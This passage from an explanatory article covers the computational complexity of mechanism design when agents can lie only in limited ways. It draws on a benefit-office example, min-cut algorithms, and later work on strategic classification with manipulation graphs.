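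To find a mechanism under which some types lie, the principal must also work out which types will lie and what they will report. Kephart identifies this as the hard part, since the problem becomes easy once the principal knows which report each type will send. But if 30 types can each send three reports, there are 3³⁰ possible combinations of reports, or more than 200 trillion.

### Recognising what lies can achieve

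A cleverer method might avoid trying every plan. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³ as opposed to 2ⁿ. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no fast method, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has one either. Particular cases of an NP-hard problem may still be easy.

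Auletta and colleagues consider a principal who has already chosen a social choice function f and asks only whether it is implementable in Green and Laffont's sense. She can quickly determine whether a truthful mechanism implements f by checking each possible lie. If none does, deciding whether any other mechanism works is NP-hard, even with one agent and two outcomes.

Their proof uses types with different preferences. Suppose the outcomes are a car and cash. Type A prefers cash and should get it. Type B also prefers cash but should get the car, and B can report A's name. The name A must therefore lead to the car, or B would report it to get cash. So A has to lie to get her cash. She can report two other names, C and D, and at least one of them must lead to cash. Another type should get the car, which requires at least one of three such names to lead to the car. With many types, deciding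 whether the principal can meet all of these conflicting requirements is a standard NP-hard problem called 3SAT.

This result depends on the difference in tastes. If everyone prefers the same one of two outcomes, the earlier test for the eight functions gives a quick answer. Each type who should get the preferred outcome must have a report that no type who should be refused it can send.

The difficulty also depends on the 1986 definition. Strausz's check, which allows free statements and banned reports, is quick.

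Auletta and colleagues also consider payments and limits on the number of lies:

| Lies that types can tell | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| At most one each, with no cycles | Quick to decide | Every function is implementable |
| Several each, with no cycles | NP-hard to decide | Every function is implementable |
| Any pattern | NP-hard to decide | NP-hard to decide |

In the middle row, a principal with money can always reach her goal, but it is NP-hard to tell whether she could reach it without money. The proof for that row uses types with up to three possible lies. Auletta and colleagues left open the case of two lies, which Caragiannis and colleagues later proved NP-hard in *Mechanism Design*.

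More outcomes can make the problem easier. *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015) gives a fast method for finding the mechanism when each type should get a different outcome, there are no payments, and every lie is either free or impossible. The principal then has to match outcomes with reports, a kind of problem for which fast methods already existed. An outcome can be matched with a report only if no type that can send the report prefers that outcome to its own. Each type must also be able to send some report that leads to its own outcome.

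### A correction about payments

Payments can make honest mechanisms sufficient even when the nested range condition fails. *Mechanism design with partial verification and revelation principle* (Yu, 2011) showed that, with payments, honest mechanisms are sufficient exactly when a condition called *strong decomposability* holds. This corrected an earlier answer by Auletta and colleagues, which applied the nested range condition to a simplified version of the diagram of possible lies.

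To check the condition, we put two types in the same group if a chain of lies leads from each to the other. The condition holds if everyone within a group can send the same reports. Kephart's proof of a more general result shows why this works. Within a group, the usual argument that honest mechanisms suffice applies, because anyone can copy anyone else's old report. Between groups, lies go in only one direction, so the principal can pay more to the groups that could pose as others.

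The condition fails in the example of the adapted car, which the office wanted to give only to moderate and severe claimants. In the earlier example, nobody could understate how severe her case was, so each type formed its own group and the condition held.

Suppose moderate claimants can also pass as mild. Mild and moderate claimants then form one group, but only the moderate ones can write "severe", so the condition fails. Before any payments, a mild claimant who wrote "moderate" would gain a car worth $6,000 to her, and a moderate claimant who wrote "mild" would lose a car worth $5,000 to her. The net gain around this cycle is $1,000, so no payments can make both of them honest. Giving the car only to people who write "severe" still works.

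In their reply, Auletta and colleagues accepted the correction and noted that their hardness results did not depend on the faulty theorem. They added that with payments "not even" the nested range condition guarantees the revelation principle. This can be true only if the condition is applied to their simplified diagram. Under the full condition, types connected by chains of lies in both directions can send the same reports, so Yu's condition holds too.

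A principal may also want to minimise what she pays agents to report honestly. Caragiannis and colleagues show in *Mechanism Design* that if some payments make honesty optimal and agents can decline to take part, one such set of payments is the lowest for every type at once. A linear programme finds it quickly. If the principal also considers mechanisms in which agents lie, finding the cheapest payments is NP-hard, even with two outcomes and at most two possible lies per type.

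### Choosing whom to accept

A principal often wants to minimize total cost, given how costly each outcome would be for each type, rather than implement a particular function. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the revelation principle fails, this problem is NP-hard even if there are only two outcomes and everyone has the same utility function. Finding the best set of types to accept is therefore hard, even though it is easy to check whether she can accept a particular set.

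The benefit office example can illustrate the proof. Suppose the office must pay 30 deserving claimants, each of whom has two letters of her own. Many impostors have copies of a few of these letters. Each person can submit at most one letter. Impostors can imitate a deserving claimant who submits no letter, so the office must accept at least one of each deserving claimant's letters, and it has no reason to accept both. It wants to choose the letters so that it pays as few impostors as possible.

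There are 2³⁰ ways to choose, and the office can't consider the claimants separately. Once it pays an impostor because of one letter, accepting his other letters costs nothing more. A letter that looks like a bad choice for one claimant may therefore be harmless given the choices made for the others.

This is a version of *MinSAT*, a known NP-hard problem. Given clauses such as "x is true or y is false", the task is to choose which variables are true so that as few clauses as possible hold. Each deserving claimant is a variable, her two letters stand for "true" and "false", and each impostor is a clause. Adding free statements or banning some letters would not help, because with two outcomes and shared preferences neither makes more functions implementable.

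Honest mechanisms can be hard to find too. Zhang and colleagues show that finding the best one is NP-hard when types have different preferences and the principal can't use lotteries, even if there are only three outcomes and the revelation principle holds. Allowing lotteries makes the problem easier, because each probability can then take any value from 0 to 1, rather than only 0 or 1, and the problem becomes a linear programme.

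### Finding the answer by cutting pipes

Zhang and colleagues do have a fast method for honest mechanisms when all types rank the outcomes the same way. It turns the problem into a network of pipes. Each type has a chain of pipes that runs from a shared source to a shared drain, with one pipe for each outcome from worst to best. Cutting a pipe means giving the type that outcome, and the price of the cut is the principal's cost. For the 100 claimants, the prices are:

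| Claimants | Cut at "refuse" | Cut at "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters | 50 | 0 |
| One letter | 0 | 30 |
| No letters | 20 | 0 |

The office wants the cheapest set of cuts that stops all the water. If it could treat the groups separately, it would cut each chain at the free pipe. To rule out lies, the method adds pipes that nobody can cut, running from each type's chain to the same level in the chain of every type that can pose as it. If the office cuts the "no letters" chain only at "pay", water crosses to the start of the "pay" pipe in the other two chains. It must then cut those at "pay" too, for a total of 30. The cheapest solution, which matches the linear programme's, is to refuse people with one letter or none and pay people with two, at a cost of 20.

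Fast methods for finding the minimum cut are well known. By the best bounds available in 2021, when there are two outcomes, doubling the number of types multiplies the time for the linear programme by about 27 and the time for the cut by less than 6. Zhang and colleagues did not run experiments, and they warn that this comparison may change as both methods improve.

The cuts assign a single outcome to each type, but with three or more outcomes a lottery may be better. Suppose three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to everyone, and anyone can report anything. The principal wants to give the middle outcome to type A and either of the other two to type B. Without lotteries, she must give both types the same outcome, so she can't satisfy both goals. But a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes is worth 2 on average, so she can offer it to B without tempting either type to lie.

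To find such lotteries, the algorithm first replaces the cost of each outcome with that of the lowest-cost lottery that the agent values equally. It then finds a minimum cut as before and gives each type the lottery whose cost replaced that of her assigned outcome. This takes about as long as the version without lotteries.

A related method handles costs that depend on everyone the principal accepts, such as an overhead she pays if she accepts anyone. With two outcomes, it requires the costs to be *submodular*, meaning that for any two lists of accepted types, the cost of their overlap plus the cost of their union is no more than the two lists' costs combined. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this covers universities that can't admit too many students, but a strict cap isn't submodular, because two lists can each be within the cap while their union exceeds it.

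### Applicants who respond to a classifier

Zhang and colleagues had in mind lenders and universities that sort applicants into classes. Every applicant wants the best class but can improve how she appears only to some extent. Someone with large debts and no job can't pass for a wealthy person with a secure career.

The companion paper, *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, tests this approach on real data. Applicants can withhold some of their information, and the principal has only a sample of past applicants to learn from. Three methods designed for this situation, including a simplified version of the cutting algorithm, did better than standard classifiers that ignored the withholding. But the methods need honest training data, and a lender's records may come from people who were already responding to an earlier classifier.

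Machine-learning researchers now call the diagram of possible lies a *manipulation graph*. Each dot is a set of features, such as an income and a credit history, and an arrow from one dot to another means that an applicant can change the first set into the second. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) credits the idea to another 2021 paper by Zhang and Conitzer, but the graph has the same structure as Green and Laffont's message correspondence.

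Researchers differ on whether an applicant can combine small changes. In the version described in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), she can follow several arrows in a row, and their costs are added together. If she takes the route with the lowest total cost, a direct change never costs more than two smaller ones, so the triangle inequality holds. If she can follow only one arrow, the chain from mild to moderate to severe can reappear, and an honest classifier may no longer be best.

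Research in this area does not always aim for truthful reporting. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) counts a decision as correct if a qualified applicant changes her features and gets accepted. By this standard, the benefit office makes no mistake when it gives a moderate claimant her grant after she exaggerates.

The same paper studies classifiers that must learn as applicants arrive one after another. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) considers a learner who doesn't know which changes applicants can make, but has a list of possible manipulation graphs. She sees each applicant's features only after any changes. If the true graph is on the list, not knowing which one it is raises the bound on her extra mistakes only by a term that grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

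In Green and Laffont's model, the agent always knows the mechanism, but a loan applicant may not know the lender's classifier. A lender might hide its classifier to discourage manipulation, but *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers* points out that applicants will still try to improve their results. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, researchers have not settled on a standard model of what applicants know.

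*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) drops the fixed limits on lying. Agents can claim any level of competence, but the principal may catch and punish those who lie.
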